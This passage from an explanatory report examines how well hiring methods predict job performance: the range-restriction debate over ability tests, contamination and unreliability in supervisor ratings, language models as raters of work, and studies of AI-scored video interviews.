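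Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) point out in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that the revised list ranks some figures that are corrected for range restriction beside others that aren't, so a gap between two methods may reflect only the correction. For example, integrity tests and ability tests tie at .31, but only the integrity figure is corrected for range restriction, because the integrity studies were predictive and reported the spread of applicants' scores. If the integrity figure is corrected only for noisy ratings, like the ability figure, it falls to .25.

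Bobko and colleagues recommend treating range restriction the same way for every predictor and publishing sensitivity analyses. They also object to ranking methods such as interviews against traits such as cognitive ability, since an interview may measure ability to varying degrees. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that "conservative estimation" refers to one narrow choice and that most of these complaints concern other choices.

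The complaint about uneven treatment is fair, but it casts more doubt on the middle of the ranking than on the top. To match structured interviews at .42, ability tests would need a U ratio of about 1.4, if the interview figure stayed the same. However, Kulikowski notes that there is much less evidence for interviews. The revision draws on 105 studies of structured interviews with 7,864 people, compared with 884 studies of ability tests with 88,894.

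### How the ability-test figure moves

The dispute over ability tests is partly about one set of records, the Employment Service studies. John Hunter's U ratio of 1.5 came from these studies, and Sackett and colleagues called it implausible for firms that never saw the scores. Ones and Viswesvaran answer that Hunter used the standard deviations printed for every sample in the test's manual, and that their own quick analysis appeared to confirm his result. They argue that an expectation about how firms hire should not override a measurement.

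That argument would be strong if the measurement were well established, but Salgado and Moscoso's *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (2019) found a ratio of only about 1.3 from the same older studies. The newer Employment Service studies suggest an even lower one. Ones and Viswesvaran also accept the 10% reduction for applicants to a single job, which lowers Hunter's own ratio to 1.35.

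With a U ratio of 1.2, the correction formula raises the revised estimate from .31 to .36 (.31 × 1.2 / √(1 + .096 × .44)). The table repeats the calculation for other ratios and for two other starting estimates, one from the medium-complexity jobs behind the old .51 and one from studies done this century.

| U ratio | Medium-complexity jobs, older studies | All jobs, 20th-century studies | 21st-century studies |
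|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | .36 | .31 | .21 |
| 1.2 | .42 | .36 | .25 |
| 1.35 | .46 | .40 | .27 |
| 1.5 | .50 | .44 | .30 |

Hunter's .51 matches the bottom of the first column, apart from rounding. Changing the range restriction correction, from the bottom of a column to the top, lowers the estimate by .09 to .14. Changing the set of studies, from the first column to the last at the same U ratio, lowers it by .15 to .20. The choice of studies therefore matters at least as much as the range restriction correction, which is the main subject of the debate.

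### Which jobs, and which decade?

Kulikowski calls the comparison of .51 with .31 "comparing apples and oranges" because the older figure, .51, covers only jobs of medium complexity. The table partly supports this objection. Of the .20 drop, about .05 comes from including a wider set of jobs and studies, and about .15 comes from removing the range restriction correction. Sackett and colleagues widened the set deliberately, because the figures for other methods also cover jobs of every kind.

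How well ability tests predict performance depends heavily on job complexity, and the difference appears even in the raw correlations. Ones and Viswesvaran break down the results of 425 Employment Service studies by type of job. The third column here shows their observed validities corrected only for noise in the ratings, using an interrater reliability of .60.

| Type of job | Observed validity | Corrected for noisy ratings only | Also corrected for direct restriction | Also corrected for indirect restriction |
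|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | .32 | .41 | .58 | .74 |
| Technician and skilled | .26 | .34 | .49 | .66 |
| Semi-skilled | .21 | .27 | .40 | .56 |
| Unskilled | .13 | .17 | .25 | .39 |

Ones and Viswesvaran recommend the last column, which uses Hunter's U ratio and a formula that corrects more strongly when firms hired on something other than the test. If the ratio is too high, those figures are too high, but the order of the rows stays the same. An employer has good reason to expect more than .31 from an ability test when hiring managers, and should expect about half that when filling unskilled jobs.

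Critics raised separate objections to the studies from this century, which average a validity of .22 after corrections. By 2000 most researchers already accepted that ability tests work, so Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the studies published since then were mainly those designed to show that some new predictor adds something, or that ability matters less than people thought. That could bias the average downward. To check, Sackett and colleagues sorted the studies by whether they had tested if a new predictor adds something and whether they had found that it does. Validity did not differ between these groups, and it did not differ significantly between published studies and ones that consultants supplied. These results were preliminary, but they are the only direct test of the suspicion in the exchange.

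Ones and Viswesvaran also doubt that ability could become less useful as work becomes more complex. Sackett and colleagues reply that a test may predict technical work as well as ever but account for less of the overall rating if teamwork makes up more of that rating. Deciding between the two views would take a study that measures technical work and teamwork separately.

The critics also cite training results. With the large correction, the Employment Service studies that measured success in training yield a validity of .56, which agrees with other research on training, much of it military. Cucina and Hayes take this agreement as a sign that the correction was right. But Sackett and colleagues found a U ratio of 1.01 in the newer Employment Service training studies, which leaves almost nothing to correct. The military had chosen its trainees partly on an ability test, so a large correction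 is at least plausible there. The agreement between the Employment Service and military results could therefore be a coincidence.

### Benchmark ranges

In a sensitivity analysis, Sackett and colleagues set interrater reliability at .52 instead of .60 and assumed that firms had hired the top 5% of applicants on a basis that correlated .50 with the predictor. They regard that as the most range restriction that could plausibly apply on average. Under these assumptions, estimated validity rose from .42 to .48 for structured interviews and from .31 to .36 for ability tests. The ranges below start from the revised estimates and use this analysis for the upper end, except where better evidence exists. Neither side has endorsed these ranges, and Ones and Viswesvaran would find the upper end for ability tests too low.

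| Method | Benchmark range | What the width reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .42 to .48 | Unknown earlier hiring methods; reliability of ratings |
| Job knowledge tests | .40 to .47 | The same, with no record of which studies were predictive |
| Empirically keyed biodata | .38 to .40 | Reliability of ratings |
| Work sample tests | .33 to .36 | Unknown earlier hiring methods |
| Cognitive ability tests, 20th-century studies | .31 to .40 | The spread of scores among applicants |
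| Cognitive ability tests, 21st-century studies | .22 to .27 | The same |
| Unstructured interviews | .18 to .27 | Two meta-analyses that differ |
| Integrity tests | .18 to .44 | Two meta-analyses that conflict |

These are ranges for the average validity. A single employer's result can fall well outside them.

Biodata has the narrowest range of estimates because researchers measured the spread among applicants in one of the two main sets of studies and found almost no restriction in the other. The upper figure for the older ability-test studies comes from Hunter's ratio after the 10% cut, the most favourable reading of the Employment Service records that also uses a realistic applicant pool.

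Range restriction explains little of the wide spread in estimates for integrity tests. A 1993 meta-analysis led by Ones gives a validity of .44 and a 2012 one led by Chad Van Iddekinge gives .18, each from about 7,000 applicants in predictive studies. Sackett and Neal Schmitt later tried to reconcile the two results but could not. Much of the 1993 data came from test publishers and is still unavailable to outsiders. The .31 estimate is the average of the two results, which may not both be right.

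Most of the remaining disagreement about ability tests comes from three inputs: the spread of scores among real applicants, the complexity of the job and the decade of the data. For interviews and job knowledge tests, the missing information is how firms originally chose the employees in the studies. New studies may need this information more often, because Sackett and colleagues expect more firms to check game-based ability tests on employees they hired using conventional ability tests.

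## How good is the measure of job performance itself?

Nearly all the validity figures for classic hiring methods are correlations with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Inaccurate ratings can make these figures too low or too high, and can make the weaker of two methods look better. The standard correction for unreliable ratings adjusts only for random error.

### Three ways a criterion can fail

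In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike called the complete final goal of a selection programme its "ultimate criterion". Nobody can observe that goal directly, so every criterion used in practice is an approximation, as the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) points out. An unreliable criterion gives the same person different results depending on who does the rating, or when. A contaminated criterion is affected by something other than performance, such as a supervisor's liking for the employee. A deficient criterion leaves out part of the job, such as how much a programmer helps colleagues.

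One measure can have several of these faults. The US armed forces used to check their entry test against grades in training courses, which came largely from written exams. Verbal ability probably counted for more in those exams than it did on the job, and the exams didn't test whether trainees could handle equipment.

Brogden and Taylor introduced the classification in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), where they complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but put little effort into constructing criteria. According to SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), their scheme has two biases besides contamination and deficiency. Scale unit bias means that equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in performance. Criterion distortion means combining the parts of a job with the wrong weights.

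A selection test's validity can depend heavily on how the performance measure weights different tasks. The Marine Corps tested riflemen on a set of practical tasks and combined the results using weights from experts. A general technical ability score correlated .51 with land navigation but only .13 with live rifle fire. Giving navigation more weight would therefore raise the ability test's validity, even with the same test and the same Marines.

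A deficient performance measure, one that leaves out part of the job, can hide a useful predictor. Suppose a job is half technical work and half teamwork, performance on the two is unrelated, and the firm records only technical work. A reasoning test correlates .40 with technical work and .10 with teamwork, while a cooperation questionnaire correlates .05 with technical work and .35 with teamwork. The firm sees only the .05 for the questionnaire and drops it. For performance on the whole job, the correlations are .35 for the test and .28 for the questionnaire.

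Readers of a validity study often cannot tell what its measure of job performance covered. Sackett and colleagues complain that many write-ups describe the measure only as, say, a composite of eight items, without listing them. Some supervisors may have rated only work quality, and others may have included cooperation or rule-breaking.

### How far do supervisors agree?

The long-standing estimate of interrater reliability for overall performance is .52, from the 1996 review *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*. Newer estimates are higher. In *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier reviews had included studies that compared ratings from an employee's direct supervisor with ratings from a more senior manager, who sees less of the work. In the 22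 samples where both raters supervised the employee directly, reliability averaged .65.

A larger review reached the same average but found that ratings of managers were less reliable than ratings of other employees. Its 2022 conference version gave .46 for managers, which Sackett and colleagues applied to assessment centres, and .61 for other employees. The published version, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), covers 132 samples and gives .57 for managers and .68 for everyone else. It advises against using a single overall figure.

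If the reliability of the job performance measure is .57 instead of .46, the estimated validity of assessment centres falls from .33 to about .30, roughly level with ability tests. An overall reliability of .65 would lower the estimate for structured interviews from .42 to about .40.

Supervisors agree less when a rating has consequences for the employee. *Meta-analysis of interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) found a reliability of .61 for ratings made only for research and .45 for those made for administrative purposes. Speer and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, .67 against .60. A 2024 experiment, reanalysed in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), suggests one reason. Participants acting as supervisors rated online workers from 0 to 100, and those who knew that the rating would set the worker's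 bonus gave about 10 points more for the same evidence.

Generous ratings harm a validity coefficient mainly because some supervisors are more generous than others, so an average worker under a lenient supervisor can outscore a good one under a strict supervisor. Many firms' ratings also bunch together. Rilke and Sliwka compared published distributions from firms with five-point scales and found that supervisors hardly ever used the two lowest grades. A firm that wants to train a model on thousands of ratings will be tempted to use its annual reviews because it already has them, but these are the less reliable kind of rating.

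### Agreement is not accuracy

In the 1980s the US military tried to measure job performance directly. Soldiers carried out tasks such as repairing a radio while a trained observer checked off each step. The National Research Council reports that in nine Army jobs, ratings of job performance correlated only .18 to .28 with these hands-on tests, while written tests of job knowledge correlated .35 to .57.

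Random noise explains only part of that weak relation. The correlation between the ratings and the hands-on tests averages .25 across the nine jobs. Correcting for noise in both would raise it to about .38 if the ratings had a reliability of .60 and the tests .72, a figure from a Navy job.

The supervisors could have been right despite the gap. A hands-on test measures what soldiers can do during a short period under observation, when most will try hard. Supervisors see what soldiers usually do, which also depends on effort. The Army's ratings seemed to reflect leadership and discipline too, which the hands-on tests did not cover, so the tests were an incomplete measure of job performance.

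Supervisors' ratings also have well-documented faults. Raters tend to let one overall impression affect their score on every item, which psychologists call the halo effect, and a longer questionnaire doesn't fix this. SIOP lists liking, expectations about the employee's qualifications and a shared ethnic background among the influences that make ratings less accurate. A 1983 research review concluded that raters tend to give higher ratings to people of their own race.

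Some of these influences vary between supervisors and behave like noise. Others, such as a preference for confident or good-looking employees, may affect most supervisors in the same way, which would raise interrater reliability.

### Production and sales records

Records of output don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, but they have the same three faults. Sackett and colleagues cite a 1988 study that counted the items supermarket cashiers processed per minute. One week's speed correlated .80 with another's, and an average over four weeks had a reliability of .95. Speed is therefore a far more reliable measure than supervisors' ratings, but it doesn't measure whether the cashier was polite or charged the right price.

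Sales figures depend on territory as well as skill. Suppose territory accounts for half the variance in yearly sales, skill for 40%, and luck for 10%. If salespeople keep their territories, one year's sales will correlate .90 with the next year's, so sales look like a highly reliable measure. But a test that correlates .40 with selling skill will correlate only .25 with sales, or .27 after correcting for unreliability.

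Here the contamination makes the test look less useful than it is. If managers gave the richest territories to the people who had interviewed best, the contamination would instead exaggerate the value of the interview. The National Research Council says that contamination generally does most harm when the contaminant is correlated with the predictor.

A firm can reduce the problem by comparing each salesperson's results with earlier results in the same territory. Similar adjustments work for call centres with different customers or factories with different machines. They are harder to make when a team produces the result together.

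### When the supervisor has seen the score

The classic case of contamination is a supervisor who knows how the employee did on the selection test. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor rating the decision-making of an employee who got a top score in critical reasoning. The rating may reflect the employee's reputation rather than the decisions they made.

A worthless test can pass a validity study this way. Suppose a test has no relation to performance, but supervisors see the scores and raise an employee's rating by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation the employee scored above average. The test will then correlate .29 with the ratings, close to the average for ability tests in the revised list. If two supervisors' ratings would have correlated .60 without the scores, they will now correlate .63, because both supervisors are responding to the same scores. Correcting for the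 unreliability of the ratings raises the test's validity to .36.

The Employment Service studies avoided this problem because the hiring employers never received the scores. Employers that buy scores from a vendor often show them to the hiring manager, who may become the new employee's supervisor. Even if the manager later forgets the score, a high one may lead to better assignments and more help in the first months, which can improve the employee's real performance. The rating is then accurate, but the score partly caused the performance it seemed to predict.

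### How the worse of two models can look better

Contamination can also reverse a comparison even when no supervisor has seen any score. Suppose a supervisor's rating has three independent parts. True performance accounts for 40% of its variance, noise for another 40%, and a contaminant that other supervisors share, such as how likeable the employee is, for the remaining 20%.

Model A's scores correlate .40 with true performance and 0 with the contaminant. Model B's scores correlate .30 with true performance and .40 with the contaminant. To find each model's correlation with the rating, multiply its correlation with each part by the square root of that part's share, and add the results:

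Model A: .40 × √.40 + 0 × √.20 = .25

Model B: .30 × √.40 + .40 × √.20 = .19 + .18 = .37

Two supervisors' ratings correlate because both reflect performance and the contaminant, so interrater reliability is .40 + .20, or .60. The standard correction divides both figures by the square root of .60, which widens the gap.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true performance | .40 | .30 |
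| Correlation with the shared contaminant | 0 | .40 |
| Observed validity | .25 | .37 |
| Validity after correcting for unreliability | .33 | .48 |
| Gain the employer expects from hiring the top 10% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Gain in true performance the employer gets | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations and use Brogden's formula. An employer that trusts the study buys model B and gives up about a quarter of the improvement that model A would have brought. Adding supervisors does not help, because averaging many ratings removes the noise but leaves the contaminant. With enough supervisors, the observed validities would rise to .33 and .48.

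With the same .30 correlation with true performance, model B only has to correlate above .14 with the contaminant to overtake model A in the study.

### Why trained models are more exposed

Training a model to predict supervisors' ratings also fits it to biases the supervisors share. The procedure uses anything in applicants' data that improves the prediction, whether it predicts good work or how much a supervisor will like the person. Scores on an ability test with a fixed answer key may also overlap with these biases, but nobody adjusted the key to increase the overlap.

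Suppose the applicants' data contain two unrelated clues. One correlates .40 with true performance and not at all with the contaminant, and the other correlates .40 with the contaminant and not at all with true performance. The performance clue alone has a validity of .25 against ratings and .40 against true performance. A regression fitted to the ratings will use both clues, with weights of about .25 and .18, which raises the validity against ratings to .31 but lowers the validity against true performance to .33. A model with more data about each person, such as word choice and tone of voice, has more chances to pick up clues that correlate with the contaminant.

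Testing the model on new people guards against patterns that arose by chance in the training sample, but it doesn't reveal a bias that supervisors share across the firm. The new employees' ratings contain the same bias, so the model will still predict those ratings well.

Empirically keyed biodata questionnaires, a classic method, have the same weakness because their scoring comes from earlier workers' ratings. The validity of interviews may also be partly contamination, since a likeable applicant may impress an interviewer and later a supervisor for the same reason. The National Research Council quotes a 1971 warning by Lee Cronbach, a leading theorist of testing, that a flawed criterion can raise one predictor's apparent validity while lowering another's. The Council's own example was the military's written entry test, which predicted scores on job knowledge tests partly because those tests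 were also written.

A model can also learn to predict an outcome other than a rating, such as who was promoted or who stayed, which creates further problems.

### Checks that help

SIOP recommends using several measures of job performance. In the example of models A and B, suppose the firm also has a production record in which 40% of the variance reflects true performance and the rest is unrelated to likeability. Model A correlates .25 with that record and model B only .19, so their order reverses. A model that predicts ratings much better than output deserves suspicion.

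The reversal alone does not prove contamination. The same pattern would appear if the 20% of the rating that supervisors share were really teamwork, which the production record misses, and model B might then be the better model. To separate the two explanations, the firm has to measure the suspected contaminant. For example, it could ask supervisors how much they enjoy working with each person, then check how much of the model's validity disappears among employees whom supervisors like equally. That test is imperfect because supervisors may like people who work well.

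If supervisors never see the hiring scores, the scores can't influence their ratings. This is easy to arrange if the firm plans it before hiring starts. Collecting ratings only for the study, and promising that they won't affect pay, should make them less lenient and more reliable. Neither step removes a bias that supervisors already share.

### Language models as raters of work

Employers can now ask a language model to rate the work itself, which would give them far more ratings than supervisors have time to make. *From Text to Insight* (2026), a paper in *Personnel Psychology*, tested this on 744 pieces of written, knowledge-based work. It compared ratings from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and from human raters against the consensus of outside experts. The best models' ratings correlated up to .62 with the experts' consensus, compared with .50 for the pooled ratings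 of the other human raters.

The models were also more consistent than people, and newer models did better than older ones. For the halo effect, the researchers report a decline of 35.6% for GPT-4 and minimal effects for the newer models.

These results support using a model to grade a report or a marketing plan. They provide little evidence about overall job performance, which includes work that leaves no text behind. *From Text to Insight* (2024), an earlier version of the paper that tested only GPT-4, said that the method suited only specific forms of performance evaluation. Agreement with experts, like agreement between supervisors, can come from shared bias. If experts and models both give extra credit for fluent prose, that bias accounts for some of the .62.

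How well a model rates performance depends on what evidence it has. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to place the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies into fifths by their performance in 2024. It put 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth, which by definition holds 20%. In this vague task it was as lenient as human supervisors. Having it rate the executives in groups of five raised the share in the bottom fifth only to 0.8%.

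The researchers then gave the model evidence from the experiment in which online workers typed text from hard-to-read images. For each worker, the model received the result on one page out of ten, along with the average and spread for all workers. Its ratings were closer to the workers' true results than human raters' were, by about 9 points out of 100 when no bonus was at stake and about 13 when one was. Telling the model about the bonus made no difference to its ratings. Rating this task is much simpler than judging an accountant's year of work, but the result suggests that a model can be useful where a firm has numerical evidence and supervisors have reasons to rate generously.

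Scores can also shift when a firm switches models. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 2,377 school essays. On a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human graders. Moving to a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. A firm that changed versions mid-year could mistake the shift for a change in its employees, and pooling scores from before and after the change would add error to any validity study.

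Sunkavalli also found that grading the same essay repeatedly made the scores more stable but no more accurate. Three remedies worked fairly well. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the halo effect. Calibrating each model on essays with human grades removed most of the difference in harshness. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays after each update detected four of the five version changes.

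### When one model family scores both the applicant and the work

The most serious risk comes from using language models on both sides of a validity study. Suppose a model scores applicants' interview answers, and a related model later scores the reports they write at work. Both models give higher scores to a polished style, which accounts for 20% of the variance in each set of scores. Even if style is unrelated to the quality of the work, and the interview scores predict nothing else about the reports, the two sets of scores will correlate at .20 (√.20 × √.20), the bottom of the range that the Office of Personnel Management calls useful.

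The usual warning signs would be missing. A model that grades the same report twice gives nearly the same score, so the criterion looks highly reliable. A second model from another company will probably agree with it too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared a subset of the ratings with human ratings. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated at about .65 with one another, even between companies. Some of those shared differences may be cases where the models were right and the human raters wrong, since fit is partly a matter of opinion.

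More accurate models share more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated .56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges whose errors correlate ρ on average, the number of independent judges they are worth is

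n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The researchers made the study's main panel of ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two sets of instructions. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using a different type of model may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models made errors in largely the same places as language models.

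Whether a model favours other models from its own family is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of some models from the same company. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a model's ratings of people's AI-assisted work with those of three human raters. The model's ratings were higher than the humans' by 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and 0.15 points for work done with Claude, but the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant. The problem in the polished-style example can arise without such favouritism if a model rewards the same irrelevant quality twice.

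An employer can avoid the problem by measuring performance with a result that no language model scored, such as the number of corrected errors or repeat orders. Where no such result exists, people who have seen neither the hiring score nor the model's rating can grade a random sample of the work. If the hiring score predicts the model's ratings of that sample much better than it predicts the people's ratings, after correcting for unreliability in both sets of ratings, the hiring model and the rating model probably share a bias.

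## How well do AI scores of interviews predict performance?

Developers mostly train automated video interviews to reproduce human ratings of the answers, not to predict job performance. This keeps supervisors' favouritism out of the training data, but the model can still learn the habits of the people who rated the interviews. Even when its scores closely match those ratings, researchers have to check separately, on people who got the job, whether the scores predict performance.

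Liff, Mondragon and colleagues measured both in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (2024). They describe a system from HireVue, a vendor of recorded interviews, that scores 15 competencies such as adaptability, composure and problem solving. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, and the fifth was at Utah State University.

### From a recording to a score

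HireVue trained the system on interviews with real applicants to many US companies, mostly for entry-level jobs. Two psychologists had to agree that a question was well structured and likely to bring out the intended competency. Each competency except communication had 4 to 12 questions and about 1,400 to 2,800 answers. Communication had far more because HireVue had it rated in every answer.

Thirty people with little experience of rating interviews scored the answers on a five-point scale from novice to expert, which describes typical behaviour at several levels. For adaptability, a novice reacts badly to a change and worries about the extra effort, while an expert sees it as a chance to learn. Before scoring each competency, the raters practised on sample answers and got feedback from experts. At least two raters then scored each answer independently, and HireVue averaged their scores.

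The software transcribes each answer with speech recognition, then converts the text into numbers in two ways. First, it goes through a long list of words, marking each one 1 if the applicant used it and 0 if not. Second, it runs the text through RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that represents a passage as 768 numbers. RoBERTa takes context into account, so "hard" gets different numbers in "a hard surface" and "a hard exam". HireVue left out tone of voice and facial expression, partly because earlier research had found that non-verbal features can widen score gaps between groups.

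A regression combines all these numbers into a predicted rating. For adaptability, the system has 9,175 numbers for each answer but only 2,829 rated answers, so an ordinary regression would badly overfit. HireVue used ridge regression instead, which picks the weights that make this total as small as possible:

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

The second term penalizes large weights, so a word gets a large weight only if it improves the prediction for many answers. A higher λ shrinks the weights further. HireVue tested different values of λ on held-out answers and chose 1,000 for every competency. It also added a third term that grows with the score gaps between demographic groups. This term narrows the gaps but slightly reduces agreement with the raters.

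The employer chooses competencies to suit the job, and the applicant's total is the average of their scores.

### Agreement with raters

On held-out answers, the model's scores correlated .66 on average with the raters' scores. The correlation ranged from .55 for team orientation to .74 for compassion.

The reliability of the raters' averaged scores was also .66. The usual correction for unreliability, dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability, gives an estimated correlation of .81 with noise-free ratings. The model therefore reproduces most of what the trained raters agree on, using only the applicants' words.

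The scores are also fairly stable. Liff and colleagues compared 181,745 pairs of scores from applicants who took the interview twice, on average about six weeks apart. Many had reapplied after not getting a job. The two scores correlated .72 on average, from .51 for safety to .82 for communication. In a study they cite, scores given by people correlated only .26 to .30, but those interviews were a year apart.

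The 15 scores overlap heavily. The communication score correlates .74 on average with the other competency scores, but only .66 with the raters' own judgement of communication. Other pairs of competencies mostly correlate between .45 and .65. An employer that buys scores for composure and problem solving therefore mostly gets two measures of how well the applicant answers interview questions. Choosing the right competencies for each job probably matters less than the number of options suggests.

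### Five employers

Liff and colleagues then compared the scores with performance at five employers. None of the employees came from the data used to train the model, so overfitting cannot have inflated the results.

| Job | Competencies scored | Criterion | People | Observed validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales, call centre | Drive for results | Revenue relative to marketing cost | 228 | .27 |
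| Sporting goods chain, call centre | Adaptability, communication, composure, dependability, service | Quality score | 165 | .23 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Communication, composure, dependability, problem solving, teamwork | Customer satisfaction | 259 | .26 |
| Maintenance at a manufacturer | Safety | Supervisor's rating | 292 | .20 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Composure, problem solving | Supervisor's rating | 180 | .23 |

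The third study was concurrent, and the other four were predictive. The average validity, weighted by sample size, is .24. With 1,124 people in total, the margin of error runs from about .18 to .29.

The performance measures differ a good deal, and each has weaknesses. The health insurer compared the revenue each salesperson brought in with the marketing money spent to get it. That figure probably depends on the quality of the sales leads as well as skill. The sporting goods chain used a weighted average of supervisors' evaluations, adherence to company standards and customer surveys.

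At the first insurance customer service centre, 259 current employees recorded interviews, and the study measured their performance with a survey that customers filled in after a call or online chat. One of the survey's three questions asked how likely the customer was to recommend the company, which depends on the insurer's prices and products as well as on the employee.

After three months, supervisors rated the maintenance workers on a single question with three options, from "not meeting expectations" to "exceeding expectations". The second insurance centre used the same kind of rating. A three-point scale cannot finely separate good workers from excellent ones, which probably lowered the correlations. The maintenance result is still notable because the AI score came from one interview question about safety.

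Four of the five jobs were in call centres, where speaking clearly is a large part of the work. A score based on what people say is more likely to predict performance there than in jobs such as accounting or welding. Validity was lowest for the fifth job, which was in maintenance.

The five results also vary less than chance alone would usually produce in samples of this size. This may be luck, but HireVue has many clients and the paper gives no criteria for including these five results. If weaker results were left out, the average would be too high.

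Other features of the data suggest that the study underestimates how well the scores predict performance. The study has performance ratings for 180 of the roughly 12,000 applicants to the second insurance centre. Hiring may have narrowed the spread of scores, but Liff and colleagues had little information on how employers had used the scores, so they did not correct for range restriction or for noise in the performance measures.

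They compare their .24 with .32, the uncorrected average for structured interviews scored by people, but the two figures are based on different jobs, firms and criteria. People did not also score the interviews at the five employers, so we cannot tell from this study whether human scores of the same answers would have predicted performance better.

### Software and recruiters on the same interviews

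In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues had software and people score the same interviews. In 2024 they advertised real openings for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and more than 3,000 people applied. They randomly assigned applicants to different kinds of interview. Many applicants invited to a recorded interview dropped out, and the main sample is the 1,019 who finished one.

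Each applicant answered five standard questions in up to two minutes each. A commercial AI tool scored the transcripts, and four professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and scored them on the same five-point scale. At least one recruiter, chosen at random, scored each applicant. Avery and colleagues do not name the tool, but like HireVue's, it uses a word checklist, RoBERTa and a ridge regression trained on human ratings, so the two studies may concern the same product.

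The AI's scores correlated .43 with the recruiters', well below the .66 that Liff and colleagues found. Noise in the recruiters' scores does not explain the difference. When all four recruiters rated the same 100 applicants, their scores correlated .66, so correcting for noise raises the .43 only to about .53, compared with .81 for HireVue's own raters. A model's scores seem to match those of recruiters in general less closely than those of the kind of people whose ratings it was trained on. The choice of scorer also affects which applicants rank highest, as men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's.

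About a year after people applied, the researchers looked them up on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. They recorded whether each person had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed now had work, and whether each person's latest job title was senior.

| Outcome on LinkedIn | AI coefficient | AI correlation | Recruiter coefficient | Recruiter correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
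| New job or role | .072 | .14 | .039 | .08 |
| Found work, if unemployed at the start | .079 | .16 | .012 | .02 |
| Senior job title | .061 | .12 | −.012 | −.02 |

About 44% of applicants had a new job or role. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one (a coefficient of .072), compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. The AI score accounted for 2.0% of the variation in this outcome (an R² of .020) and the recruiters' scores for 0.6%. The correlations, which are the square roots of these shares, are .14 and .08. The paper's text gives the AI coefficient as .095, but that would imply an R² of nearly .04, so the .072 in the table is more likely to be right.

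Measuring an outcome as yes or no lowers its correlations. If getting a new job reflects an underlying employability that follows a bell curve, the correlations with that employability would be about .18 and .10, which are still low.

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI predicted employment success substantially better than the recruiters did. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that the AI score predicts success. When they put both scores into one equation for new jobs, the AI coefficient was .068 and the recruiters' was .009. The difference of .058 has a standard error of .033, and if the two scores predicted equally well, chance would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. For finding work, the probability is about 5%.

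The gap is clearest for senior titles, but the researchers had not registered that outcome in advance. Someone who already had a senior title when they applied would count as a success, so part of the gap may exist because experienced people give better interview answers. Once the researchers controlled for experience, education, employment status and job type, the AI coefficient was only marginally significant.

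A separate tool scored the applicants' résumés. Among people who completed an interview, the résumé score had a correlation of about .11 with getting a new job, which was between the correlations for the recruiters' scores and the interview AI's scores. Using the résumé and interview AI scores together raised the R² to .030, and adding the recruiters' scores did not raise it further.

### Getting a job is not doing it well

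None of the three LinkedIn outcomes measures job performance. A person can find work quickly because they live in a big city, know the right people or accept a lower salary. Someone who does excellent work for an employer they like may not have changed jobs a year later. The study therefore provides no validity coefficient comparable with the .24 from Liff and colleagues or with the averages for classic methods.

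Employers usually interview applicants before hiring them, so people who simply interview well could score high with the AI and also get a new job, even if they are no better at the work. Avery and colleagues say that most Fortune 100 companies use this AI tool, so a few applicants may have faced the same algorithm elsewhere. In that case, the tool would be partly predicting its own decisions.

The recruiters seem to have wasted information from the later answers. Their scores on the first question correlated above .80 with their scores on each later question, compared with about .5 for the AI. Adding questions two to five barely improved the recruiters' prediction of who would get a new job, but steadily improved the AI's. Avery and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which a first impression influences later judgements. The recruiters could instead have correctly seen the same general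 quality in every answer, but then their scores should have predicted better than they did.

The recruiters' scores also changed with the time of day and predicted new jobs less well late in the day. Nearly half their scores fell between 3 and 4, whereas the AI's scores were more spread out. There were only four recruiters, so these patterns could reflect those individuals as much as human judgement in general.

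Having more recruiters score each applicant would not have closed the gap with the AI. If all four had scored every applicant, averaging their scores would have raised reliability from .66 to about .89. By the standard formula, the scores' correlation with getting a new job would then have risen from .08 to about .09. The AI's advantage, if it is real, must come mostly from something other than reducing random error.

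### When an AI asks the questions

In the studies so far, software scored recordings. An AI voice agent conducts the interview itself, asking follow-up questions over the phone. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested one with PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting firm that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies.

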